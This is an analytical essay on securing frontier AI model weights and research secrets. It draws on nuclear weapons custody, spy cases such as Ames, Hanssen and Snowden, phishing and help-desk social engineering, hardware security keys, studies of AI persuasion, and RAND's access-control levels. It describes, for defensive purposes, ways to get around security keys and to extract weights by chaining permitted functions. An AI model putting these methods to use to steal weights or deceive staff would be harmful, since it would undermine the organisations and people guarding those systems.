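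Supervision can also become a formality. In 2014, after a series of incidents in the nuclear forces, the Secretary of Defense ordered two reviews. According to GAO, the reviews found that the reliability programmes were too complex and that frequent, intrusive inspections had left units more concerned with passing the next inspection than with whether their people were reliable. Units had reported many of the wider problems in their self-assessments, but many senior leaders did not know the conclusions.

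Eighty years without a theft cannot by itself rule out a substantial risk. If the chance of a theft were 3.7% a year, a record that clean would still occur about one time in twenty, and the chance of at least one theft in five years would be 17%. *A Perfect Record*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, makes the general point that assessing the risk of something that has never happened means relying on little data and a good deal of subjective judgement.

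Near misses provide some evidence about this record. In August 2007 an Air Force crew in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed the mistake for about a day and a half. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan studied many such episodes for his book *The Limits of Safety*. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his judgment that the military had controlled its weapons less successfully than people thought during the Cold War, but more successfully than anyone should reasonably have expected.

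The arsenal has also probably never faced the thief that AI developers worry about most, a highly capable state, because the states best equipped to steal an American warhead already had their own. The clean record is therefore mainly evidence of security against terrorists, criminals and disturbed or greedy employees, who are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

### Secrets that lasted for decades

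The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, began work in 1961, and the government did not admit that it existed until 1992. The office relied on large aerospace contractors, so many people must have known about it. If 5,000 people knew, even Grimes's lowest leak rate would give a 47% chance of exposure over those 31 years.

American newspapers had named the office by the early 1970s, long before the government did. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold Soviet intelligence a manual for one of the newest satellites. Still, the office built and flew several generations of satellites under this secrecy, and the Soviet Union had to obtain such details through individual betrayals. The secrecy succeeded if the aim was to delay and limit what an adversary learned, but not if it was to prevent every leak.

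Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a commercial example in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Several people told him that an hour's conversation would be enough to give away a quantitative trading firm's whole advantage, yet such firms keep their edge. This is hearsay, and the firms' rivals do not run spy services. Still, it is one of the few examples where the secret is ideas in employees' heads, as it often is at an AI developer.

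### Spies and leakers

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is probably the closest historical match to a race for advanced AI. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that the FBI checked the background of every one of them. Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, lived on site, could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues, and had to report unusual contacts.

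Soviet intelligence nevertheless had several sources at Los Alamos, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design, and a common estimate is that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Hall never faced charges, and his role became widely known only in the 1990s. Historians publicly identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. Insider leaks continued after the war. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that both Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, America's other centre of weapons design, have had serious cases of foreign agencies getting classified weapons information from insiders.

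Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working for the organisations responsible for catching spies. Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet counter-intelligence, sold the names of American sources from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and passed polygraph tests during that time. Hanssen began spying in 1979 and continued, with breaks, until the FBI arrested him in 2001. He worked in FBI counter-intelligence, so he could search its database for his name to find out whether anyone suspected him. According to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), he also knew which career moves to avoid because they would have led to a polygraph test.

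Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered NSA computer systems, copied a huge number of classified documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. The agency learned the scale of the theft only afterwards, and officials conceded later that year that they might never know everything he had taken. A state that obtained an AI model through an insider would have no reason to publish it, so the developer might never learn that it had been stolen.

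Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who looked after computers, posted classified documents to an online chat group for months before his arrest in April 2023. His superiors had already caught him taking notes on intelligence he had no need to see and had told him to stop. The Air Force inspector general found that some people in his unit knew about much of this behaviour and deliberately did not report all of it, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. The Air Force disciplined fifteen people.

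Outsiders can also steal secrets through less secure organisations. Ladish's *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how China stole designs for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion. The thieves broke into less secure contractors and used them to reach the others. Chinese state hackers also took 22 million personnel records from the US government, including forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Thorough vetting therefore creates a record of staff members' weaknesses, which the organisation must also protect.

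### Thefts of nuclear material and ten bad assumptions

Nuclear material has fared worse than nuclear weapons. Bunn and Sagan report that insiders carried out or helped with every nuclear material theft whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone secretly removed bulk material and nobody noticed it was missing, so they think insiders were responsible for those thefts too.

The finding that every known theft involved insiders doesn't show what share of insiders steal. It would be equally true if one employee in a million were a thief. It also suggests that fences and guards work fairly well against outsiders, since none is known to have succeeded without inside help. Schouten cites research by Hegghammer and Dæhli suggesting that the difficulty of recruiting insiders at nuclear facilities has deterred terrorists.

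Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide because nuclear operators share information about safety accidents routinely but have nothing comparable for security failures. They drew on other fields too, among them banking, the military and bodyguards. Each of their ten lessons warns against an assumption that had failed somewhere:

| Assumption | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| Serious insider problems happen in other organisations | Indira Gandhi kept Sikh bodyguards after a crackdown on Sikh separatists, and two of them killed her in 1984 |
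| Background checks solve the problem | A trusted employee of many years stole 1.5 kg of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant in 1992 |
| People will act on red flags | Army colleagues heard Major Nidal Hasan justify suicide bombing for years and kept giving him good reviews; he shot thirteen people dead at Fort Hood in 2009 |
| Insiders do not conspire | A group at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1998 |
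| One strong measure is enough | Testers secretly defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal they tried, in about five minutes on average |
| Culture and grievances do not matter | At the Y-12 uranium site in Tennessee, guards tired of false alarms let an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters reach the storage building in 2012 |
| Insiders do not know how to get round the defences | Hanssen checked the FBI's files for signs that it was investigating him |
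| Staff follow the security rules | Managers at Y-12 told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target |
| Only malicious acts matter | John Deutch, a director of the CIA, handled highly sensitive secrets on an insecure computer connected to the internet |
| Prevention makes preparing for failure unnecessary | Operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant thought a severe accident "practically unthinkable" and barely planned for one |

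These cases were chosen because they were failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often such assumptions are wrong. Bunn and Sagan say that serious insider problems are relatively rare and that nuclear power plants do not routinely break their security procedures.

A two-person rule makes theft harder to arrange, but it can fail if insiders conspire. In a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat, yet groups committed about 10% of the insider crimes in one database. The rule can also fail when both people are loyal, if an attacker coerces them. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland targeted a bank vault that only two managers together could open, so they took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million.

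The red-flag cases closely resemble Teixeira's. In a study of people who sabotaged their employers' computer systems, 97% had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. That figure leaves out employees who worry their colleagues but never do anything, but the warning signs in Hasan's case were clear. His superiors faced a cumbersome removal process, needed psychiatrists, and knew he would soon be someone else's responsibility. Sharif Mobley, later arrested in Yemen as an alleged member of al-Qaeda, worked at five American nuclear plants and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it, though the rules required them to. An AI developer would be in the same position if it had a reporting rule but employees had no reason to follow it.

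### When more guards make a site less safe

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned against responding to the attacks of September 2001 by putting more guards around nuclear sites. Guards may make less effort because they expect someone else to respond, and managers who feel better protected may take greater risks. Every additional guard is also another person who might help the attackers. In a database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

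Sagan illustrated slackening with a simple model, which Bunn examined in a reply. Suppose that one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and that each added guard lowers everybody's individual chance by 15 percentage points. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, its overall chance is:

1 − (1 − e)^n

Here n is the number of guards and e is each guard's reduced chance of stopping the attack. Together, two guards have an 84% chance of stopping it, five have a 56% chance, and six have none.

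Bunn objected that the result depends on how much guards slacken as more are added, which nobody knows. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's chance by 0.85, five guards reach about 92%. If the multiplier is 0.95, nine guards exceed 99%. He thought the multiplying versions more plausible because many sites use large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that a sixth guard makes the rest useless. He added that a small force may lack the people for a two-person rule, and that one traitor among twenty defenders does much less harm than one among five. He proposed using data from mock attacks to settle the question.

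Neither of them claimed that the right number of guards is always small or always large. For an AI developer, the relevant number is how many administrators and security engineers have wide access through their jobs; Snowden was an administrator. Hiring fifty more people to watch the engineers could reduce the risk from engineers but add fifty people who can read everything. The overall risk therefore depends partly on whether the new watchers can also copy the material they protect.

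### What the NSA changed after Snowden

Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after Snowden's leaks, told AI Frontiers how the agency had changed. "We had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats," she said. The agency began to treat every individual as a possible security risk. Two authorised people must now approve decisions about sensitive data and other high-risk tasks. The agency also monitors its staff for unusual behaviour, and independent auditors look for breaches of the rules.

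The NSA had handled secrets for sixty years by 2013, yet strikingly it still had to learn this. The changes are fairly ordinary, and a company could copy all of them without a government's legal powers. But Neuberger led the reforms she describes, and the article gives no figures on incidents before and after them.

Later cases suggest that the reforms may have helped to catch insiders but did not stop them. In 2016 investigators discovered that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had been taking classified material home for about two decades and had continued after the Snowden affair. In 2017 another contractor, Reality Winner, printed a single NSA report and mailed it to a news site. The agency found from its records that six people had printed the report, and the FBI arrested her within days of the news site asking about it. Catching an insider after a theft is useful to a developer trying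 to deter a first theft or stop a second, but it is too late to protect a secret that fits on a few sheets of paper.

### Evidence missing on both sides

Most public knowledge of these institutions comes from their failures. Ames and Snowden are famous, but an officer who refused a bribe, or a thief who gave up because a door needed two keys, usually leaves no record. Agencies also have reasons to keep quiet about plots they have stopped, since an announcement would tell the next spy what to avoid. Anyone who counts only the public disasters will therefore underestimate how well the defences work.

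Undetected spies, by contrast, make the record look better than it is. Hanssen went uncaught for more than twenty years and Seborer escaped public notice for more than seventy, so there are presumably others. Ladish argues that most attacks by state actors are never detected, since most of the targets on leaked NSA lists do not appear among publicly disclosed intrusions. That comparison probably overstates the share that go undetected, since a victim may detect an intrusion and say nothing, and some listed targets may never have been successfully attacked. Still, it is direct evidence that counts of known breaches are too low.

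Nobody knows the size of either bias, so we can't assume that they cancel out. They affect different kinds of secret differently, because a theft is easier to notice when something disappears. Somebody will eventually notice that a stolen warhead is missing, and even the missiles flown to Louisiana by mistake were found within two days. The absence of known warhead thefts therefore probably means that there have been none. Stolen nuclear material is harder to notice, because someone can take a little at a time from a large stock. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an agency that reports no thefts of files may have missed them.

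The safekeeping of nuclear warheads offers AI developers little reassurance, because model weights are files that a thief can copy without removing the originals. A developer would have to detect the act of copying, which is easier because the weights are so large. Since a theft could leave nothing missing, an AI company's statement that it knows of no theft is much weaker evidence than the same statement from the keeper of a missile store.

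### How AI developers differ from these institutions

A government has wider powers to screen staff, as Ladish pointed out, and it can threaten leakers with prison. Aschenbrenner treats such powers as a main reason why the government would have to help secure the most advanced AI. He reports that a high-level security expert thought China would probably still obtain the weights if that were its top priority, even after an all-out private effort. The expert said that getting the chance down to single digits would take more or less a government project. This is one unnamed person's guess from 2024, and it implies that the state could reduce the risk. American companies do have some legal backing, since the Justice Department can prosecute the theft of trade secrets, as it did with Linwei Ding. But prosecution comes after the loss and does little to a thief who has already moved abroad.

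The nuclear workforce is also easier to vet. A standard government background check can take months or years, and AI Frontiers concludes that investigators might be unable to complete one for a large share of the people an AI project would want. It cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. People who handle nuclear materials must be American citizens. A Defense Science Board task force, which Schouten cites, listed that requirement among the causes of staff shortages, so the restriction makes hiring harder even for an institution without commercial rivals.

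AI developers have rivals, whereas Los Alamos could tell its scientists where to live because there was a war on and they had nowhere comparable to work. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up if they were ordered to move to rural North Dakota. Aschenbrenner argues that security is in the national interest even if it slows research. If it slows American research by 10%, the country keeps 90% of its progress as an advantage over China, which he thinks is better than moving at full speed and having everything stolen. He concedes, as Ladish does, that a company acting alone may lose out, so his argument supports a rule that binds every developer.

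Nuclear weapons also spend almost all their time in storage, while a commercial model answers questions from millions of strangers, so RAND's doubts about protecting an internet-connected model have no equivalent in weapons custody. Nevo told AI Frontiers that cryptographers have had decades to establish that using a key 100 million times does not reveal it, but that nobody can yet give the same assurance about a model's weights.

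AI developers have an easier task in one respect, because they have fewer people to vet. The reliability programme alone covered more than 10,000 people in 2016, whereas only a few dozen might need to be able to copy a model's weights. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that thousands of people across the companies had access to the most important research secrets, but that probably only dozens at a given company needed the details of a given breakthrough. If he is right, the companies could have avoided much of this exposure.

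### Which versions of "hopeless" survive

No institution in this history could have guaranteed that nothing would ever leak, so the mildest version of the pessimists' claim is true. Most people who have run such institutions would agree with it.

The most extreme claim, that security cannot make theft any slower, costlier or riskier, is wrong. All known thefts of nuclear material needed an insider. Kampiles could sell one satellite manual but not the whole programme, and Winner was arrested within days. Some of RAND's interviewees made the narrower claim that security cannot hinder a state's top-priority operations. The evidence against that claim is thinner because such operations are secret. But even when its spying succeeded, the Soviet Union had to recruit and run its sources individually over years, and it lost many of them.

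The claim that developers cannot keep their ideas from states holds up fairly well. Los Alamos had isolation, censorship and wartime patriotism, yet people who carried much of its central design in their heads still passed it to the Soviet Union. Secrecy may have gained the United States a year or two, and the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium before it could use the design. An AI developer's rival needs computers and engineers to exploit a stolen method, but it may already have both. The trading firms are the main counterexample, though nobody knows how they would fare against an intelligence service. Important ideas should be expected to reach a determined state, with a delay that depends on how many people know them.

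This history does not settle the claim about weights. The good record with warheads involves objects that someone would notice were missing and that rival states had little need to steal. The bad record with documents comes largely from organisations that let one person copy a great deal alone, as the NSA did before 2013. A set of weights is also much larger than anything Ames or Hanssen handed over. A proper test would be a large digital secret that a major state badly wanted, that only a few people could reach and that remained where it was for years. Such secrets may well exist, but an agency that has kept one has no reason to disclose that.

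## Making human error and deception less costly

Honest employees fall for tricks often enough that researchers can measure the rate, which they can't do well for betrayal because it is so rare. In two large trials, 32% and 56% of staff clicked on at least one simulated phishing email, a message that imitates a trusted sender to get the reader to open a link or hand over a password. Whether one click is enough for an attacker to steal a model depends on what the attacker can do next, which an organisation can change far more easily than it can change its people.

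### How callers got into Twitter

On 15 July 2020, a group led by a 17-year-old took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and dozens of others. They used the accounts to ask the public for bitcoin, promising to double it. TechTarget reports that they took more than $118,000. New York's financial regulator investigated and compared their methods to those of "a traditional scam artist", according to Fox Business' *Twitter hackers trick employees by posing as IT workers, NY probe finds*.

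The attackers looked up employees' names and job titles. Then they phoned, said they were from Twitter's IT department, and offered to fix a problem with the VPN, the software that connects staff at home to the company's network. SC Media's *Twitter hackers lured employees to give up VPN credentials* explains that the story was believable because all the staff were using the VPN and often had trouble with it. The caller sent each employee to a copy of the real login page. While the employee typed a password there, the attackers entered it on the real page. That triggered a request for confirmation, which some employees approved.

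The Twitter attackers deceived four people, according to Alicyn Cooley, who described the regulator's report on a New York University law blog. Some of the first victims could not use the tools that control accounts, but their logins let the attackers read internal pages and decide whom to call next. The National Law Review reports that the attack took about 24 hours, from the phone calls to the bitcoin messages. The regulator also faulted Twitter for having no chief information security officer at the time, according to CyberScoop.

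A company with thousands of employees will always have a few who believe a caller like that. The confirmation step didn't help because the person confirming that everything was in order was the one who had just been fooled. Twitter could do little to make its staff less trusting, but it could have reduced how much access a few logins gave and changed what was required to log in.

### What training achieves

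Most large employers try to teach their staff to recognize phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested such training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider, between January and October 2023. The provider sent every employee one fake phishing email in each of eight months, using ten different designs. It had randomly divided the staff into five groups. Employees in four groups saw a training page if they clicked the link, while those in the fifth saw only an error message. The training pages differed in whether they were interactive and whether they discussed the email that the person had just fallen for.

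Trained employees clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more, with only 1.8% of recipients clicking on a warning about their Outlook password but 30.8% clicking on a notice about vacation policy. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had done so at least once, including hundreds who had ignored the previous seven emails. The provider's compulsory annual security course made no visible difference, as people who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

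One reason is that most employees didn't read the training page. Over half the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Employees who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who didn't, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes an earlier trial with a worse result. Over 15 months, a large company in logistics, finance and transport sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Half of the employees were sent to a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, and the other half clicked 3,087 times. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed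 the survey, so this is only a hint about the cause.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in older records from 19,341 university staff. People who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that a mistake without consequences can embolden people. Some page designs, such as those that urged staff to report suspicious emails, largely removed the effect.

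These trials tested the cheap training that companies buy, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that live, one-on-one teaching might work better. They also describe a smaller follow-up by Lain's group in which training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning staff of the consequences of failing again, so the benefit may come mostly from the reminder.

Even a training course several times as effective would not reduce an AI developer's risk much. Suppose that 50 people can reach the model weights and that a phishing email has a 10% chance of fooling each of them, about the typical rate at UC San Diego Health. The chance that at least one of them clicks is 99.5%, or 98.7% if training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points.

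Two other measures did better in the trial by Lain and colleagues. A short warning above the fake emails cut clicks by almost two thirds, from 3,964 to 1,427. However, the company put warnings only on its own test emails, so some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. The company also added a button for reporting suspicious messages. Employees who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the fake emails they received, and about a tenth of all reports arrived within five minutes. At those rates, if 50 such employees received the same email, about eleven would report it, one of them in the first five minutes. These reports are useful against a mass mailing, but less so against a caller who uses a password while the employee is still typing, or a spy service that writes to only two people.

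### Keys that do not work on a false site

A hardware security key is a small device that an employee plugs into a computer or holds against a phone to log in. It replaces the code or confirmation request that failed at Twitter, and it works like this:

1. When the employee registers the key with a website, the key creates two linked numbers. It keeps one secret and gives the site the other, which the site can use to check a signature but not to make one.
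2. At each login, the site sends a new random number.
3. The browser passes that number to the key, along with the address of the site that the employee is really on.
4. The key finds the secret that belongs to that address and uses it to sign the random number and the address together.
5. The site checks that the signature is genuine and that both the number and the address are its own.

On a false site, the process fails at the fourth step. The address differs from the real one, if only by a letter, so the key has no secret for it and can't sign. Forwarding the random number from the real site doesn't help the attacker, because the browser still reports the false address. An employee who is fooled and wants to help could read out a six-digit code, which works for anyone who enters it before it expires. With a key, there is no code to read out, and the secret never leaves the device.

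Google began requiring such keys for all its employees in early 2017. In July 2018 it said it had had no confirmed takeovers of employees' work accounts through phishing since the requirement began. This is weaker evidence than a trial because it is the company's own statement, covers only one kind of attack, and has no comparison group.

In August 2022, very similar phishing text messages reached employees of two internet companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. Twilio employees typed their passwords into a false page, and the attackers reached customer data. Three Cloudflare employees made the same mistake, but the company required a hardware key for every login, so the attackers could not get in with the passwords alone. Ho and colleagues conclude their study by recommending this kind of technical defence over training. They mention hardware keys and password managers, which fill in a password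 only on the correct site, but warn that both can be awkward to use.

### What a key leaves open

A key protects the act of logging in, so attackers look for ways in that don't depend on it.

One way around security keys is through the help desk. Employees lose their keys, and somebody has to be able to replace them, so an attacker who convinces the help desk that he is an employee without a key receives real access. An attacker can also exploit any weaker login that a company keeps as a backup, such as a code sent by text message.

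Contractors are another weak point, since they often log in through their employer's systems and under its rules. The British retailer Marks & Spencer suffered a very costly cyberattack in April 2025. Its chairman told a parliamentary committee that July that the attackers had impersonated someone convincingly and that their entry had involved a third party.

Misconfigured storage can expose data without anyone being deceived. In 2023, security researchers revealed that Microsoft's AI research staff, while publishing some training data, had shared a link that opened a far larger store of internal files, including backups of two employees' computers. The link required no login, so a security key could not have prevented the exposure.

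A security key also gives no protection when an employee logs in to the real site and then does something harmful. The employee may be acting under threat, like the bank managers in Northern Ireland whose families the robbers held hostage, or an attacker may have persuaded them to do it. In 2025 Google's security researchers described a group that phoned companies' staff and persuaded them to connect a malicious program to their customer database. The employees were logged in properly and approved the connection themselves. That August, Google disclosed that similar activity by the same group had affected one of its own databases in June and exposed small businesses' contact details. The 2018 claim can still be true, because nobody needed to steal a Google employee's login.

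The phishing trials provide little evidence about this last kind of deception. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues planned a fake "CEO fraud" email, in which a supposed boss asks for something, but cancelled it because it caused so much confusion.

Most remedies are procedural rules. For example, a help desk can refuse to replace a key until the employee has appeared in person or a manager has confirmed the request on a known number. Such rules are slow and annoying, and they work only if staff make no exceptions, even for a caller who is polite, plausible and desperate.

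### How AI changes the contest

AI makes it easier to tailor deception to individuals. In the opinion piece *AI's Wetware Problem*, Brantly, who directs a university technology laboratory, writes that attackers used to choose between sending everybody the same crude message and spending time researching one person to write something that would work on them. He argues that language models and leaked personal data are making mass messages more like the researched kind.

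The trials suggest that using AI to tailor phishing emails could raise click rates substantially. The company in the study by Lain and colleagues deliberately used mass-market emails, and at UC San Diego Health the best email drew 17 times as many clicks as the worst. If AI lets an attacker send every recipient an email as effective for them as the vacation notice, click rates around 30% may become normal. There is less direct evidence on AI-written phishing. In a small 2024 trial with volunteers, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that emails researched and written entirely by AI models drew about as many clicks as those by human experts.

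The evidence on persuasion in conversation is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. In them, 6,923 people chatted by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. Three experiments measured opinions on British policy questions on a scale of 0 to 100. AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, had been paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

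The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did only as well as debaters they had coached for a rematch. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

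It is unclear how far these findings apply to the staff of an AI developer. The participants were paid volunteers giving an opinion or a few pence to strangers. They had no rule to follow, no reason to suspect an attack and no job to lose. The experiments did not test whether someone could be talked out of a rule, such as a help-desk worker's duty to see a badge before issuing a key.

On the phone, an AI system cannot deliver 300 words in a second, so it would probably lose its advantage over the best human talkers. But an AI that only matched coached champion debaters would still be more persuasive than most fraudsters, and an attacker could run a thousand such callers at once. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the average shift in opinion produced by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading matters to someone who hopes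 to win an employee over to a cause and have them act on it much later, though not to a caller who wants a password and needs to be believed for only a few minutes. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that for future research.

More convincing deception doesn't affect a hardware key, because the key checks that a site's address matches the one it was registered with. But it makes the remaining gaps more dangerous, especially wherever a person can grant access because a request sounds right.

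### When human error does show that a system is insecure

The formula for betrayal needs one more term to cover deception. Suppose that a trick fools each of N people with probability p, and that a fooled person gives the attacker what he wants with probability q. The chance that the attack succeeds at least once is:

1 − (1 − pq)^N

With 50 people and a p of 30%, an attacker is practically certain to succeed if every fooled employee gives him what he wants. If only one in a hundred does (a q of 1%), the chance is 14%, and it rises to 26% if AI doubles p to 60%. The one in a hundred is an invented figure, but the example shows why the risk can be tolerable even when p is large. It also shows why training, which lowers p a little, achieves much less than a design that lowers q a lot. The formula is optimistic because it treats each person's q as independent, whereas a single flaw in the help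 desk's procedure could let an attacker into every account.

Statistics about human error usually measure neither p nor q. Brantly writes, without giving a source, that people account for more than 90% of successful breaches. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM report in which phishing was the most common cause of breaches, at 16%. The two figures probably count different things. Both cover only successful attacks, so they leave out errors that did no harm, such as those of the three Cloudflare employees who typed their passwords into a phishing page. Figures like these show where attackers get in, but they don't measure how often an error leads to a breach.

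Human mistakes are evidence that an organisation is insecure only when a single mistake is enough to cause a loss. This is the case when a storage link is open to the world, or when an administrator can copy the weights alone, because anyone who controls that administrator's computer can copy them too. It is also the case when one person's judgement is the only barrier, as at a help desk that may issue a new key to anyone who sounds convincing. The developer can change the design in these cases.

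A developer has fewer options when the secret is an idea, because a researcher can reveal it to someone posing as a recruiter without logging in to anything. For such secrets, q is close to 1, so evidence that people are easy to deceive is direct evidence that the secrets are at risk.

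## Limiting what one person can take or change

The surest way to lower q, the chance that a fooled employee gives an attacker what he wants, is to give each employee access to less. This also limits what a traitor can do, even if the developer doesn't know who the traitor is. A developer would probably start by listing the people who can reach the weights, and might end up using sealed rooms with no internet connection.

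RAND sets out what it would expect at each security level, as a starting point for security teams rather than a pass-or-fail test for companies.

| Level | People with access | Where the weights are | Approval | Outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | The whole development team concerned | On servers, never on laptops | A login with a hardware key | No cap |
| SL3 | 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access | In a few central locations | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several, including a senior executive, for a new copy | For example, 1% of the weights' size a year for staff who run their own code |
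| SL4 | As at SL3 | On machines physically separate from other systems | At least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that guards the weights | For example, 5% of the weights' size a year over all connections |
| SL5 | Nobody works alone | On a completely isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices | Several people for anything that leaves the network | 50 GB a month from the isolated network |

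### Fewer people and fewer copies

A developer can't say who has access to the weights until it knows where all the copies are. Under RAND's SL2, the developer should search its network for untracked copies that researchers may have made, or block new ones. Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said in the talk *Security* that researchers at AI companies still sometimes kept weights on their own laptops in May 2025. The task force brings together people from AI companies, government and the security industry to work out how a developer could reach SL5.

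An extra copy on a server that many people can read can defeat the purpose of a short access list. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying the company in a given year. If 50 people can reach the official copies, the chance that at least one of them will betray the company that year is about 5%. If 500 people can read a forgotten server that holds another copy, the chance is about 39%.

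At SL3, staff can no longer make extra copies of the weights on their own, and RAND limits how many people may have each kind of access. At most 100 may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. If each person again has a 1 in 1,000 chance of betrayal in a given year, the chance of at least one betrayal is about 10% among the 100 and 2% among the 20. The group most likely to include a traitor is therefore also the one whose members can take the least.

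Taking access away from people who never used it has almost no downside. Further cuts start to slow work down, which is why RAND's interviewees disagreed about reducing the list of people with access to a few dozen. RAND suggests easing this trade-off by letting more people work with a model without being able to read out its weights.

### Narrower ways to use the weights

RAND describes three designs. In the first, the security team approves a short list of functions, and staff can use only those. A public chatbot already works this way, since users send text and get text back. Researchers who want to train a model further could have two more functions that don't return the weights, one to run the model forward and one to pass corrections back through it.

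Approving a function takes some care. One that reads a single weight by its position looks harmless, but an engineer could copy the whole model by calling it once for every weight. It is also dangerous to let engineers choose the score that the model is trained to improve, because they could define it as the value of one weight and then read the score. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft standard, points out that today's AI chips have no mechanism to stop someone from combining permitted operations to steal the weights.

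The second design lets researchers run any code they like, but on a server that releases very little data, for example 400 kilobytes an hour. In the third, staff can do anything with the weights, but they work in a room where the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices. The room is expensive to run for many people, and it is secure only if nobody can hide a device or carry much out in their memory or on paper.

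Many existing tools don't fit any of these designs. RAND notes, for example, that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gives users full access to the weights. A developer that wants narrow interfaces therefore has to replace tools its researchers use every day or move their work into the room.

### Requiring a second person

Anthropic described a working two-person rule in its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, the safeguards it requires for models above a certain level of danger. An employee who needs a model's weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

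The effect of such a rule depends on how easily a traitor can get the second approval. With N and p as in the formula for betrayal, and a for the chance that a traitor gets an approval, the yearly chance of a theft is:

1 − (1 − pa)^N

If each of 50 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor, the chance that at least one of them is a traitor is about 5%, and without a two-person rule, one is enough. If a traitor finds a willing partner one time in ten, the rule cuts the chance of a successful betrayal to about 0.5%.

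The rule would do even better if the 50 people were fully independent. The chance of two or more turning traitor in the same year would be only about 0.1%, because a group that already had one traitor would have roughly a 1 in 40 chance of containing another. That estimate is too optimistic for an actual company, because a foreign service that has recruited one employee can ask him which colleagues are in debt or unhappy, and it can introduce its recruits to each other. Friends and relatives also recruit one another, as they often did in Herbig's espionage cases.

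The figure of 0.1% also covers only cases where both people turn in the same year. If traitors usually go unnoticed for five years, the chance that two are in place at any given time is about 2.6%, even if they turned independently. They would still have to find each other, which is easy if the same intelligence service runs both.

A bad request can get through even if the second person is loyal. Someone who receives twenty requests a day may approve them by habit, and few people like to question a friend's reasons. An attacker may also have taken over the second person's computer. If approvers let half of all bad requests through, the chance of a theft is 2.5% a year, five times the chance when a traitor needs a willing partner.

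Rotating the approvers makes it harder for a traitor to line up a partner in advance. Thiergart and colleagues quote US government guidance that suggests rotation, and add that one of the two people should be a specially vetted custodian. They also recommend splitting cryptographic keys so that neither person can use a key alone. These measures don't stop people from approving requests out of habit. To address that, RAND's SL3 requires security staff to review every sensitive action before it goes ahead. The 24-hour wait at SL4 gives other people time to notice a suspicious change and block it. It also stops an attacker who controls several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change in the same night.

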